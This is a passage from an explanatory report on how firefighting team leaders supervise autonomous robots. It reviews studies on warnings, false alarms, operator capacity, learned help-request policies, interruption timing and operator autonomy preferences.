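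The warnings helped most when there were six robots. The median number of robots that stopped fell from two to zero, and people steered a straying robot back about two seconds sooner, a large share of the six seconds they had. The warnings had little effect on the score. Participants earned ten points for every second a robot spent on its path, and the warnings added an average of 172 points, about 2% of the 9,000 that six robots could earn in a run. With three robots, people steered a straying robot back about one second sooner, but the warnings made no significant difference to the number of stops.

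The warnings also changed where people looked. More than half the participants said that when the warnings were on, they used the map mainly to steer robots back. One began by watching the robots but soon decided that "it was much easier to just watch for the warning signs". Another dealt with each warning immediately and lost sight of the other robots. Six people still preferred the map.

Bahodi and colleagues worry that this harms situation awareness. They may be right, but their evidence is what participants said afterwards. When the warnings were on, they covered every deviation that participants had to correct, so participants could ignore the map without missing any. A stronger test would have included something visible only on the map, such as a robot following its planned path towards a person.

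The solvent plant has plenty of events like that. If ground robot 1 wedges a fire door open, it hasn't strayed, stopped or broken a rule about opening doors, so no alert goes off. The team leader will learn of it only if she looks at the video, and an orange icon for the other robot makes her less likely to look.

In the experiment, about 81% of participants said they had tried to steer straying robots back themselves instead of waiting to see whether the robots recovered. Robots corrected themselves in a median of 18% of cases with six robots and no warnings, and a median of 0% in the other three arrangements.

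That 18% is not a clear measure of trust. Two participants said they were more lenient when they had many robots, and people rated the robots as more capable when there were six, but others said they had just been too slow. The experiment's design also made the larger group look better. One robot went astray every five seconds regardless of group size, so each robot in the group of six strayed about half as often as each robot in the group of three.

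One participant supervising many robots noticed some deviations late, found that the robots sometimes went back by themselves, and trusted them more as a result. An operator who hears nothing until a robot has recovered could come to believe that it always recovers. In the sortie, the team leader might conclude from a few successful retreats that the gas rule keeps the robot out of trouble, without knowing how often the robot had needed the rule.

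Five participants wanted the warnings on the map, which would let people see a warning and the robot's surroundings together. Bahodi and colleagues didn't test this design, and it could still draw attention to one part of the map and away from the rest.

### Naming the rule and giving the reason

The simplest remedy is to put the rule in the message. Instead of "ground robot 2 has stopped", the team leader would read "14:19, workshop: gas rule, reading 12, limit 10, backed out four metres". She would then know which rule to look at if she disagreed, and could see that the reading was just over the limit.

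TRADR's warnings about tasks likely to fail gave reasons of this sort, but nobody compared them with warnings that gave no reason. Researchers at the US Army's research laboratory and their colleagues made such comparisons in experiments with software that recommended plans.

In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016), participants guided a simulated convoy of three vehicles while watching for threats and keeping in touch with command. Software called RoboLeader suggested route changes, about a third of which were wrong. One group saw only the suggestions, the second also saw the reasons for them, and the third group saw more detailed reasons.

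Participants who saw the reasons did better than those who saw none, and were less inclined to accept a bad suggestion. But those who saw the most detail did worse and deferred to the software more than those who saw only the reasons, probably because the added detail, which included the age of the information, was ambiguous. Someone who learns that a report of fog is an hour old still has to decide whether the fog has lifted, and accepting the suggestion is easier than deciding.

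Another experiment from the same year had more favourable results. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants chose between two plans for a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. The software recommended the wrong plan in three of eight missions. Participants chose better when the software showed the reasons for its recommendation, and better still when it also showed its uncertainty. Neither their workload nor their response time increased. A review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) also found that such explanations had a promising effect on situation awareness and performance without adding workload.

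On balance, this supports giving a reason, though the benefit may be smaller for notifications about rules. In both experiments, people had to accept or reject something, so they had an incentive to read the explanation. A notice that a robot has already backed away from vapour requires no decision, so a busy team leader may skim it.

Late messages can also contain ambiguous detail. Each of the five workshop messages needs the time of the event, or the team leader will think that the vapour has just appeared. But "seven minutes old" is hard to interpret in the same way as the hour-old fog. It would be better to add what has happened since, for example that the robot has left the workshop and nobody has measured the air there again. This makes the message longer but, unlike amber, it gives her something to do.

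### Keeping a log of rule activity

Naming the rule does nothing for the 12 retreats that produced no message. A log can cover those without interrupting anyone. For the gas rule, it might look like this at 14:40:

| Gas rule, ground robot 2, 14:00 to 14:40 | |
|---|---|
| Readings received | 480 of 480 expected |
| Readings that triggered the rule | 20 |
| Places | Corridor 12, workshop 5, loading bay 3 |
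| Time spent on retreats | 20 minutes |
| Messages | 3 at once, 5 late, 12 suppressed |

The line about readings matters because an empty log is as ambiguous as a screen with no notifications. If the log recorded only triggers, it would be empty both when the air was clean and when the sensor was disconnected. TRADR's task triggers never fired in the 2017 evaluation, so a log that depended on them would have shown no activity during a busy exercise.

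Receiving all 480 readings doesn't prove that the sensor works, because a sensor clogged with mud may keep sending readings that are all too low. Comparing its readings with those from the other ground robot's sensor in the same place would help detect this, as would a quick test before the sortie.

The TRADR results also suggest that automatic records could be more complete than manual ones. For the sortie in which the firefighters entered only 23% of the tasks and updates by hand, Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues estimate that the software would have recorded 73% if its triggers had worked. For another sortie, the figures were 56% and 88%. Logging a rule should be easier than logging a task, since the software has to check the rule's condition anyway.

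The firefighters liked the idea of a list that updated itself, but said it could cause confusion at a critical moment if it wasn't completely correct. An 88% complete list is in some ways more dangerous than a 23% complete one, because people will rely on it.

A log also helps only if someone opens it. Bahodi and colleagues' participants settled within minutes on the easiest way of watching, and a team leader under pressure would probably do the same. One simple improvement would be a small counter beside each robot on the map, with no flashing or sound, showing how often its rules had triggered in the past ten minutes. If the counter kept climbing while the robot sat in the corridor, the team leader could notice and open the log to find out why. Nobody seems to have tested such a counter, and the health bar suggests that even a quiet indicator takes some attention.

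### Comparing behaviour with and without a rule

A log shows what the robot did under a rule. To see the rule's effect, the team leader also needs to know what the robot would have done without it. Software could show her both, either as a preview before she accepts a rule or as a replay afterwards. How far she can trust the comparison depends on what the rule controls.

A replay is almost exact for a rule that only affects messages. The three-metre filter doesn't change where the robot goes, so the software can replay the recorded sortie without the filter and list the 12 messages the supervisor would have received. After seeing the list, she would probably change the filter at once.

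The effects of rules that make the robot ask first are a little harder to estimate. If the robot had asked before entering each office, it would have waited at every door for an answer, delaying the rest of the search. The software could add a typical waiting time and get a reasonable estimate, but it couldn't determine which offices the supervisor would have told the robot not to enter.

When a rule changes the robot's movements, its path with the rule soon differs from its path without it. With the gas rule, the robot backed out of the corridor 12 times. Without the rule, it would probably have driven down the corridor once and carried on, and most of the later triggers would never have occurred. The rule therefore took 12 minutes in the corridor and prevented perhaps one journey through vapour, rather than 12.

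The recording can't show how dangerous that crossing would have been, because the robot never got far enough to measure the air at the other end. Software could simulate the rest of the crossing and draw it as a line down the corridor, but that line would be based on a guess about the vapour. The preview should stop where the measurements stop, or draw the simulated part so differently that nobody mistakes it for a record.

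No experiment seems to have given robot operators paired views of this kind, so their value is still uncertain. One of Bahodi and colleagues' participants asked for something similar, a prediction of how likely a straying robot was to recover by itself, which would have helped them decide whether to step in.

For message rules, the team leader can also make the comparison live by switching the filter off for a few minutes while the robot keeps working. She would get some messages she didn't need, but she would have heard about the corridor while the robot was still in it. She shouldn't test the gas rule this way.

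## Choosing when the robot should alert or ask for help

To design a better message filter, someone has to decide how sure the software must be before it interrupts the team leader.

Suppose each robot checks itself every ten seconds and scores how likely it is to need help, using signs such as spinning wheels or a map that has stopped growing. If the score passes a threshold, the robot sends an alert. With a low threshold, nearly every robot in trouble sends an alert, but so do some that are just turning around. Raising the threshold reduces these false alarms but means more real trouble goes unreported.

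### How many alerts are true

The base rate, *b*, is the share of checks in which the robot really needs help. The hit rate, *h*, is the share of those checks that produce an alert. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of all the other checks that produce an alert anyway. True alerts therefore come from *b* × *h* of all checks and false ones from (1 − *b*) × *f*, so the share of alerts that are true is

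*b* × *h* / (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose the robot needs help in 2% of checks, and the software has a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. The share is then

0.02 × 0.95 / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 28%

Nearly three in four alerts are false, even though the software sounds accurate, because the robot is in trouble in only 1 of every 50 checks. Raising the alert threshold might lower the hit rate to 80% and the false-alarm rate to 1%. About 62% of alerts would then be true, but the software would miss more problems.

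| Per 1,000 checks | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Problems caught | 19 | 16 |
| Problems missed | 1 | 4 |
| False alarms | 49 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 28% | 62% |

A robot makes 1,000 checks in nearly three hours. Over that time, the higher threshold gives the team leader 39 fewer false alarms per robot but misses three more problems. The higher threshold is better if one missed problem does less harm than 13 false alarms. That's probably true when a robot is stuck behind a chair, since she will soon notice it anyway. It's much less likely to be true when a person is on a roof, so the drone's roof alert should have a lower threshold than the stuck-robot alert.

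The base rate also varies by location. If a cluttered corridor raises it from 2% to 20%, 83% of alerts at the lower threshold are true. A team leader who learned in the open yard to ignore alerts would then be ignoring mostly true ones in the corridor.

These figures are calculated for each check separately. But a stuck robot would fail check after check, so the software should merge those failures into one alert.

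### What false alarms and misses do to trust

People depend on an alarm by acting when it sounds (compliance) and by doing other work while it is silent (reliance). One might expect false alarms to weaken only compliance, and misses to weaken only reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 80 trials, the gauge left its safe range and the student had to press a button. Some students had no alarm, and the others had one of three kinds.

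| Alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | Mean response time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 0.82 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 |

Students whose system often gave false alarms took more than twice as long to respond as students with no alarm, and were worse at telling failures from normal readings. Yet 56% of their alarms were true, twice the share at the plant's lower threshold.

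These students also did worse at the joystick task than those with the perfect alarm, even when their alarm was silent. Their alarm never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge during those periods. False alarms therefore weakened reliance as well as compliance. Misses weakened only reliance, since students with the miss-prone alarm responded to it about as quickly as those with the perfect one.

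Part of the difference may come from how noticeable the errors were. The alarm prone to false alarms sounded 72 times and the miss-prone one eight times, and a false alarm is hard to overlook. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, made the two kinds of error equally noticeable for 68 people who monitored drones with a collision-avoidance aid. Both kinds then lowered trust by a similar amount, but people complied with the aid more when it was prone to misses and relied on it more when it was prone to false alarms.

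The consequences of an error matter too. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that a false alarm on a driverless train may only cause a delay, so people may be more troubled by a miss. It also cites an experiment in which software missed a fault while highlighting a healthy area, which did more damage than the two errors separately. An alert about ground robot 1 while ground robot 2 is in trouble would be a similar mistake.

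Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may lead people to see the automation as error-prone in general. If so, frequent false alarms from the stuck-robot alert could make the team leader slower to act on the roof alert. Giving the two alerts different sounds might help her judge them separately, though neither experiment tested this.

### How many robots one person can supervise

Even true alerts take up attention, and an operator can attend to only so many robots. A common way to estimate the limit uses two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to restore its performance. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, give the maximum number of robots, known as the fan-out, as

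neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each robot has a neglect time of 120 seconds and an interaction time of 30 seconds, one operator can handle five robots. After attending to the first robot, she has 120 seconds before it needs attention again, which is enough time for four others. The "plus one" in the formula counts the first robot.

This assumes that the robots are identical, that they have separate jobs and that she reaches each one the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped the last assumption by adding waiting time to the interaction time. If each robot waits 30 seconds for attention, the limit becomes

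120 / (30 + 30) + 1 = 3

In one experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated aircraft on a bombing mission. Aircraft waited in a queue for 35 seconds on average while the operator dealt with another one. When the operator hadn't realised that an aircraft needed attention, it waited 264 seconds on average. Counting waiting time cut the estimated number of aircraft one operator could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on what help the software gave.

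The 36% cut came with software that armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another version predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes to relieve them, but its users focused so much on perfecting the schedule that they overlooked aircraft that already needed attention. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. Still, the long unnoticed waits suggest that helping operators notice trouble would help more than speeding up their replies.

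In the first of four experiments in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007), 16 people guided a simulated robot through a maze while solving arithmetic problems. They either drove it directly or gave it waypoints. The robot occasionally got stuck. In some runs, an attention aid alerted them to this with an alarm and a flashing icon, while in others they got no notice.

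Without a notice, people were significantly slower to attend to a stopped robot when it was following waypoints than when they were driving it. With the notice, that difference disappeared. The notice was more useful at the higher level of autonomy because people had become absorbed in the arithmetic. The delays lasted only a few seconds, and people had one robot to watch. In the six-robot study described earlier, Bahodi and colleagues' warnings also brought help about two seconds sooner.

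False alarms use up some of the time that an aid saves. Suppose the team leader needs 15 seconds to look at a robot and dismiss a false alarm. Over 1,000 checks per robot, she would spend about 22% of her time on false alarms from three robots at the lower threshold, compared with 4% at the higher one.

Her other duties also reduce the number of robots she can handle. If she spends 90 of a robot's 120 seconds of neglect time on the radio, she can attend to only one other robot before the first needs her again. Her limit falls from five robots to two, even without any waiting.

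The formula can also underestimate what people can do. *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance* (Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich, 2003) used measurements from 13 people to predict how well 23 others would direct three robots to a series of goals. The method, which built on the same two times, worked reasonably well until the mazes became complex and the robots needed frequent instructions. In those conditions, people did better than predicted.

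Goodrich, McLain and colleagues later explained that this happened because people spread the robots out and used whichever was nearest to a goal, instead of guiding each robot to its own goal in turn. They called this strategy a "zone defense". The team leader could do something similar by keeping one ground robot on each floor, so that she spends less time sending robots up and down the stairs.

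According to Bahodi and colleagues, Breslow and colleagues adapted the formula to predict when a supervisor would fail to prevent damage to an aircraft, and used the prediction to time alerts. Timing alerts is a better use of the formula than setting a fixed team size, because the number of robots an operator can handle changes from minute to minute.

### When an operator's help is useful

An operator's help may not improve matters even when the alert is correct and she responds promptly. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 11 novice, 11 intermediate and five experienced operators.

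Each person watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels and could step in once per tunnel by placing a waypoint. The robot's movements up to that point came from a recording, so everyone saw the same thing. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much ground the robot covered after the intervention.

Novices intervened earliest, reacting to obvious signs such as the robot stopping or coming close to a wall. Intermediate and experienced operators gave the robot longer to recover. The robot did not cover significantly more area after novices intervened than it did alone. The other two groups did significantly better than both the novices and the unaided robot.

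Novices had trouble choosing waypoints as well as timing their interventions. Some of their waypoints pointed the robot in an unhelpful direction or caused detours. In one tunnel, novices and intermediates sent it into a narrow passage without recognising the difficulty. A request for help could improve the timing of a novice's intervention, but the novice would also need to know where to send the robot.

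In another tunnel, the robot covered more ground on its own than with human help. It made steady progress until late in the run, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. An alert triggered only when the robot stopped moving would not have flagged the choice.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to who could help. Novices rated theirs at 7.0 out of 10, experienced operators at 6.8 and intermediates at 4.2, although only 19 of the 27 people answered. Most participants preferred the robot to ask for help rather than having to decide for themselves when to step in. This preference seemed stronger among novices, but the effect of expertise wasn't statistically significant.

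The evidence about expertise is limited. The study had only five experienced operators, and allowing one intervention per tunnel may have changed when people used it. The statistical tests also appear to treat each person's four runs as runs by four different people, which would make the differences between groups look more certain than they are.

The third experiment in the 2007 paper gives some support for the experienced operators' patience. Eleven people directed three simulated robots trying to catch three opponents, and sometimes left the controls to play Tetris. Teams tended to finish sooner when the robots could change their own behaviour, for instance by backing away from an obstacle when stuck. A robot that tries this first may not need to send an alert, if backing away is safe.

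### A robot that learns when to ask

A simple rule for asking might be to call the operator whenever the robot has barely moved for 12 seconds. But the robot may be about to free itself, or the operator may be unable to help. In November 2026, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, described a policy that takes account of both possibilities. It uses two signals, each scored from 0 to 1:

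- **Ability to progress alone.** This predicts how well the robot will explore without help. The researchers calculated the training scores from periods when it was working autonomously, leaving out those when it was following a person's waypoints.
- **Usefulness of intervention.** This predicts how much a person's help will improve exploration, based on the new ground that robots covered after past interventions.

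A neural network estimates both scores from the robot's recent movement and exploration, the time since its last alert, and a map of nearby obstacles. Learning to predict the scores helps the network pick out information that matters to the decision, but they don't trigger an alert directly. A separate part of the network estimates the total future reward from asking for help and from carrying on, and the robot chooses the option with the higher estimate.

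The researchers defined the reward as follows:

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot explores new ground in a time step | +1 |
| The robot explores no new ground | −1 |
| It asks, a person intervenes and the explored area grows | Between 6 and 11 |
| It asks and a person intervenes, without progress | −1 |
| It asks, nobody intervenes and it makes progress anyway | −1 |
| It asks, nobody intervenes and it stays stuck | +1 |

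For a successful intervention that adds *A* square metres, the exact reward is

1 + 10 / (1 + *e*⁻ᴬ)

An intervention that adds three square metres already earns 10.5 of the possible 11, so the policy can gain little more reward from an excellent intervention than from a good one. The reward also does not depend on how busy the operator is. A request that interrupts the team leader's call to the crew earns as much as one made in a quiet moment, if both lead to the same progress.

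A robot that makes progress after an intervention might have done so without it, so the researchers replayed 40 situations with and without human help under closely matched conditions. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more on average with help, so the interventions seemed useful overall.

The researchers trained the policy on recordings of 134 simulated missions instead of experimenting on operators. They turned the recordings into more than 99,000 training sequences. The missions came from the dataset behind the 2025 expertise study, and a model of how novices and experts place waypoints supplied additional interventions. Recordings can't show what would have followed a request the robot never made, so the training method penalised optimistic estimates for choices that were rare in the data.

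The researchers compared the policy with three simpler ways of deciding:

- **Threshold:** the robot asked if it moved less than four centimetres for more than 12 seconds, or if its explored area didn't grow for ten seconds.
- **Score-based:** the robot asked if its predicted ability to progress alone was below 0.2 and the predicted usefulness of help was above 0.2.
- **Bandit:** a method called LinUCB estimated the reward for asking and for carrying on, added a bonus for uncertainty and chose the higher total. Unlike the learned policy, a bandit treats each decision separately and doesn't plan for later ones.

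They tested all four in 100 simulated missions, half with interventions modelled on experts and half on novices. The simulated people always replied immediately.

| Simulated operator | Method | Area explored (m²) | Recovery time (seconds) | Area explored per alert (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Threshold | 199.0 | 70.5 | 8.3 |
| | Score-based | 218.6 | 43.8 | 14.6 |
| | Bandit | 224.3 | 38.7 | 16.8 |
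| | Learned policy | 232.0 | 29.1 | 21.1 |
| Novice | Threshold | 189.7 | 100.6 | 4.7 |
| | Score-based | 205.4 | 63.5 | 10.8 |
| | Bandit | 205.8 | 56.7 | 13.2 |
| | Learned policy | 217.0 | 41.2 | 16.7 |

The learned policy explored the most area with both expert and novice operators, and its lead over every alternative was statistically significant. However, simpler methods achieved much of its improvement over the threshold. The bandit achieved about three-quarters of the gain in area with expert help and a little under 60% with novice help.

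The researchers also trained versions without one or both of the two signals. With novice help, the version without either signal explored 198.6 square metres, less than the score-based method. Adding only the signal about the robot's ability to progress alone raised this to 215.9, almost as much as the full policy, while adding only the signal about the usefulness of help raised it from 198.6 to 203.8. With expert help, the two signals contributed similarly. Knowing when the robot can manage alone therefore seems especially valuable when the person's help is unreliable.

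In the physical experiment, 20 participants, most of them novices, supervised a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot robot as it explored outdoors. Each did three ten-minute sessions in random order, one without alerts, one with threshold alerts and one with the learned policy. They also had to check images of objects the robot had detected.

| | No alerts | Threshold | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
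| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (out of 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned policy led to about 14% more exploration than threshold alerts, with fewer interruptions and less reported workload. This is strong evidence that the choice of when to ask matters, especially since the policy had trained only in simulation. Participants recovered the robot slightly faster after the policy's alerts, but that difference wasn't significant, and neither were the differences in trust or in how useful people found the alerts.

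The researchers didn't test the score-based and bandit methods with people, so the physical experiment can't show whether the more complicated learning was worthwhile. The experiment also used only one robot, so it didn't test how people divide their attention among several. The workload result is encouraging, but it may not hold for fire officers, because interrupting a radio call with a crew is harder than setting aside images to check later.

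A learned policy like this would suit the plant's requests for help with navigation, such as when the robot needs a route past a fallen shelf. It shouldn't replace the door rule, which requires approval every time. The policy is rewarded for exploring new ground, so a robot that could open doors would have no reason to ask before opening one that held back vapour if it led to more rooms.

### Interrupting now, waiting for a pause or batching

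A robot's requests can also arrive when people are least able to answer. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, simulated delivery robots that needed staff to load them, receive their deliveries and sometimes clean them. The simulation replayed working days from 33,079 recorded transport requests at a German university hospital. One dispatch rule forecast how much staff time each robot would need and chose robots when doing so was expected to reduce late deliveries.

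Under that rule, 46% of robot missions started when no porter was free, compared with 18% when the software chose the same share of missions at random. The forecasts included the porters' work, but the rule was designed to reduce lateness, so it could still allow an interruption if that made a delivery faster.

In a simulation with assumed handling times, Siwek and Świetlicka allowed a robot mission only when workers were free to support it. This halved calls to staff and reduced lateness, mostly because the hospital used robots less often. Average lateness was still lowest when porters made every delivery. Despite the simulation's assumptions, the results are a good reason to consider the operator's availability when deciding whether the robot should ask for help.

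A stuck ground robot needs help, but it can choose when to interrupt. McFarlane (1998), in *Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction*, compared four methods in an experiment with 36 people: interrupting immediately, letting the person choose when to respond, having software choose a suitable moment, and interrupting on a schedule. He found trade-offs among the methods.

More recent research supports waiting for a natural break in a task. *Counting the Wait* (2026) notes that people tend to be slower and make more errors when they resume work after an interruption. Interruptions between tasks are less disruptive than those in the middle of one. For the team leader, the end of a radio call is one natural break.

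The choice depends on what she loses by waiting. Let *K* be the harm from interrupting her now instead of at the next pause, *c* the harm from delay per second, and *m* the expected number of seconds until that pause. Waiting is better if

*c* × *m* < *K*

Suppose, with invented figures, that interrupting a call to the crew does ten points of harm and the call has 40 seconds left on average. Delaying a stuck robot's request does 0.1 points of harm per second, or four points by the end of the call, so the request should wait. If vapour is moving towards the crew, delaying the alert does five points of harm per second, or 200 points by the end of the call, so the robot should interrupt.

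| Message at the plant | When to send it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Person on a roof, or vapour near the crew | Immediately | A delay could cost a life |
| Ground robot stuck in a safe place | When the call ends, or after 60 seconds | Only the search is losing time |
| Rooms searched | Together, before each update to the commander | She doesn't need to act on each one |

A message that waits for a pause needs a time limit, since one call may lead straight into another. The 60-second limit in the table starts when the robot gets stuck. A separate setting controls how long the robot then waits for a reply before deciding alone.

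Batching suits information that the team leader needs but doesn't have to act on at once. If ten rooms are clear, one message before she briefs the commander is less disruptive than ten separate ones. But with a batch every ten minutes, the average message is five minutes old when it arrives. Reports that the robot has retreated from gas shouldn't wait for a batch, because the delay can make it hard for her to tell where and when a rule took effect.

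A request that arrives during a pause should also be quick to answer. In the fourth of the 2007 experiments, 30 people planned routes for three robots that had to reach their targets at coordinated times. One display let them change individual routes on a map, while the others showed arrival times, exposure to risk or both. People found the map harder to use, and the plans they made with it exposed the robots to more risk.

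That was a planning task, so applying its result to alerts is an inference. When a ground robot needs a way round a fallen shelf, it could offer the team leader two routes, one two minutes longer and the other closer to the solvent store. She could choose one in the few seconds before the next call, whereas drawing a new route on the floor plan might take her all of that time.

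## Fitting autonomy settings to the individual operator

A message schedule that suits one team leader may irritate another. One likes to hear about each room as soon as a robot has searched it, while another wants messages only when he has to act. Software could easily store different settings for each leader, but it's harder to say whether it should, because most of the evidence concerns what operators say they want or what they choose, and either can differ from what helps them.

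### What firefighters say they want

In 2021, Leijnse asked people to imagine sealing leaking barrels of flammable liquid near a fire while software monitored the wind. Three work agreements determined what would happen if the wind turned the fire towards them. One specified whether the software alerted only the firefighter or also the team leader, another whether the alert gave information or advice, and the third whether the software could send a robot to take over the job.

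Thirteen firefighters and 11 specialists in human-machine teamwork contributed to the research, but many only joined interviews or group discussions. Just 12 people worked through the scenario online and rated the quality of each agreement from one to seven.

| Agreement | Eight specialists | Four firefighters |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to alert | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Information or advice | 4.63 | 6.25 |
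| Whether a robot may take over | 4.75 | 5.25 |

With so few people, one answer can change an average a lot. Without the one firefighter who disliked the robot agreement, the firefighters' average for it would have been 6.3.

In the workshops, firefighters said the right message depends on the recipient's role. The person at the barrels only needs to know that he has to leave, while his team leader needs the readings behind the warning because she decides what happens next. They also expected people to stop using a system that sent needless alerts, such as one about a change in the wind when they were sheltered between buildings. These are good reasons to fit messages to a person's job and location, which a brigade can do without asking about personal preferences.

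The scenario began with all three agreements filled in, so the software would send advice to both people and could send the robot. Nine of the 12 participants kept these settings, and the other three switched off the robot. But when asked separately whether the software should be allowed to send a robot, five participants said no. At least two of them had apparently left on a setting they would have refused if asked. People often keep whatever setting they are given, which is known as a default effect.

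The thesis's abstract says that tailoring notifications and behaviour through work agreements will "likely improve team performance" significantly. The evidence for this is weak. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether each of three designs would lead to good decisions. The firefighters' averages ranged from 6.0 to 6.5, and the specialists' from 4.1 to 5.6. The 5.6 is too high because it counts a "not applicable" answer as an eight. Without that answer, the average is 5.3.

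Leijnse also built a computer simulation in which the wind strengthened, the software sent its warning and a robot took over the last three barrels. The firefighter's and team leader's replies were scripted, so the simulation showed only that the agreements could work together in software. Leijnse did not measure a team's performance or compare tailored notifications with standard ones. The thesis is therefore evidence that most of these people expected a benefit, but not that there would be one.

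A second study from the same European project, *Team Design Patterns for Participatory Development of First Response Human-Agent Teaming* (Beuker, Mioch and Neerincx, 2021), looked at how much the software should decide. It surveyed 19 firefighters who lead or plan incident responses. The firefighters worked through two simulated gas leaks online, with software that gave either information alone or information and advice. They then saw how a third version would have made three of the decisions itself, and chose which version they wanted for each decision.

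For alerting the public, 74% of respondents chose the version that gave advice, and the same share were willing to let the software act alone to warn their own crews inside the danger zone. They were more divided about its role in deciding where to send the teams that measure gas. Hazardous-materials officers, who usually make that decision, tended to give the software less freedom than commanders and policy makers did. Some firefighters chose the same version for all three decisions, and others varied their choice. *Designing Human-Agent-Teaming for First Responders* (Beuker, 2021), a thesis on the same survey, adds that preferences also depended on the circumstances of the disaster.

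A profile that stored one preferred autonomy level per person would therefore fit many of these people badly. The door rule and the roof rule probably need separate settings, even for the same team leader.

Beuker and colleagues recommend software that can adapt its style to the person and the decision. This would accommodate the differences they found, but they had no evidence that it would improve anyone's work. Participants answered 87% of the questions about the unfolding situation correctly, and the informing and advising versions made no difference to their situation awareness. They were also filling in a survey, without the pressure and workload of a real incident.

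### Wanting more control as the risk rises

People also seem to want more control when a mistake would be serious. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 young adults about four versions of a household robot. Participants rated how far each would preserve their sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their consequences. From the ratings, the researchers built a statistical model, which gives these scores out of five for a user who hasn't expressed trust in outsiders:

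| Who controls the robot | Sense of agency |
|---|---|
| The user drives it | 3.4 |
| The user teaches it, and it then works alone | 2.5 |
| The manufacturer programs it, and it works alone | 1.5 |
| A professional drives it remotely | 1.4 |

The second and third robots both work alone, yet participants felt much more in control of the one they would teach. By analogy, a team leader may feel more in control under a door rule she wrote herself than under an identical one from brigade headquarters, though the study didn't test this. She could also feel in control of a rule without knowing what it does.

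Participants mostly preferred robots that worked alone for watering plants and fetching the mail, but they overwhelmingly wanted to drive the robot themselves for preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine. Preferences for feeding the dog and playing a board game with an ill mother fell in between, and the second choice for these tasks depended partly on whether people trusted a professional operator.

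These participants judged descriptions and a video without driving the robot. Some ranked the robot they would drive themselves lower because they doubted they could control it well.

### What people choose when they have a dial

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, gave 24 people direct control over how much a robot arm helped them. Participants steered the arm with a joystick towards a bottle or a golf ball on a tee. A dial set α, the robot's share of the steering:

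direction of movement = α × robot's direction + (1 − α) × user's direction

With the dial at 0, the user did all the steering, and at 1 the robot did. Even at 1, the arm moved only while the user was pushing the joystick. Participants could turn the dial before or during an attempt, and the researchers recorded eight attempts by each person, or 192 in all.

The average autonomy setting was at or near 0.5 in 53.6% of attempts and around 1 in another 20.3%. People did all the steering in 4.7%. In 66.7% of attempts, the setting didn't change after the start.

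The dial started at 0.5 every time, including in training, so the results don't establish that most people want to share control equally. Collier and colleagues chose the midpoint to avoid pushing people towards either extreme, but they acknowledge that it may have drawn people towards the middle instead. They also suspect that using the dial during the task took too much attention. The 66.7% isn't a count of people who kept the midpoint, since it includes attempts in which somebody changed the setting beforehand and then left it alone.

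A simple model shows how little the midpoint figure reveals about preference. Let *q* be the share of attempts in which people leave the dial wherever it starts. In the remaining attempts they choose freely, and *p* is the share of those in which they choose the midpoint. With a dial that starts at 0.5, the share of attempts near the midpoint is

*q* + (1 − *q*) × *p*

Two very different groups of people could produce the observed result:

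| | Many want the midpoint | Many leave the dial alone |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the midpoint when choosing freely (*p*) | 50% | 20% |
| Leave the dial where it starts (*q*) | 7% | 42% |
| Near the midpoint if the dial starts at 0.5 | 54% | 54% |
| Near the midpoint if the dial starts at 0.1 | 46% | 12% |

Starting the dial at 0.1 would show which group was using it. People might be quicker to change an extreme setting than a moderate one, so an experiment should try several starting points. Until someone does this, the result is better evidence about how people use a dial than about how much help they want.

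The study also suggests that a dial offers more precision than people can use. In a separate test, most participants couldn't distinguish settings that differed by 0.1, but more than half could when the difference was 0.2. A scale from 0 to 1 therefore has about six settings that people can tell apart. Only 15.6% of the 192 attempts included a change large enough to notice.

More help from the robot produced shorter paths but a weaker sense of agency. Earlier studies cited by Collier and colleagues found a similar tension. In a 2016 study by Gopinath and colleagues, people who could adjust a robot's assistance chose settings that performed worse than the best one, even after trying the best one. In a 2011 study by Kim and colleagues, people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm for three weeks. Full autonomy took less effort, but those who controlled the arm manually were more satisfied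 on average.

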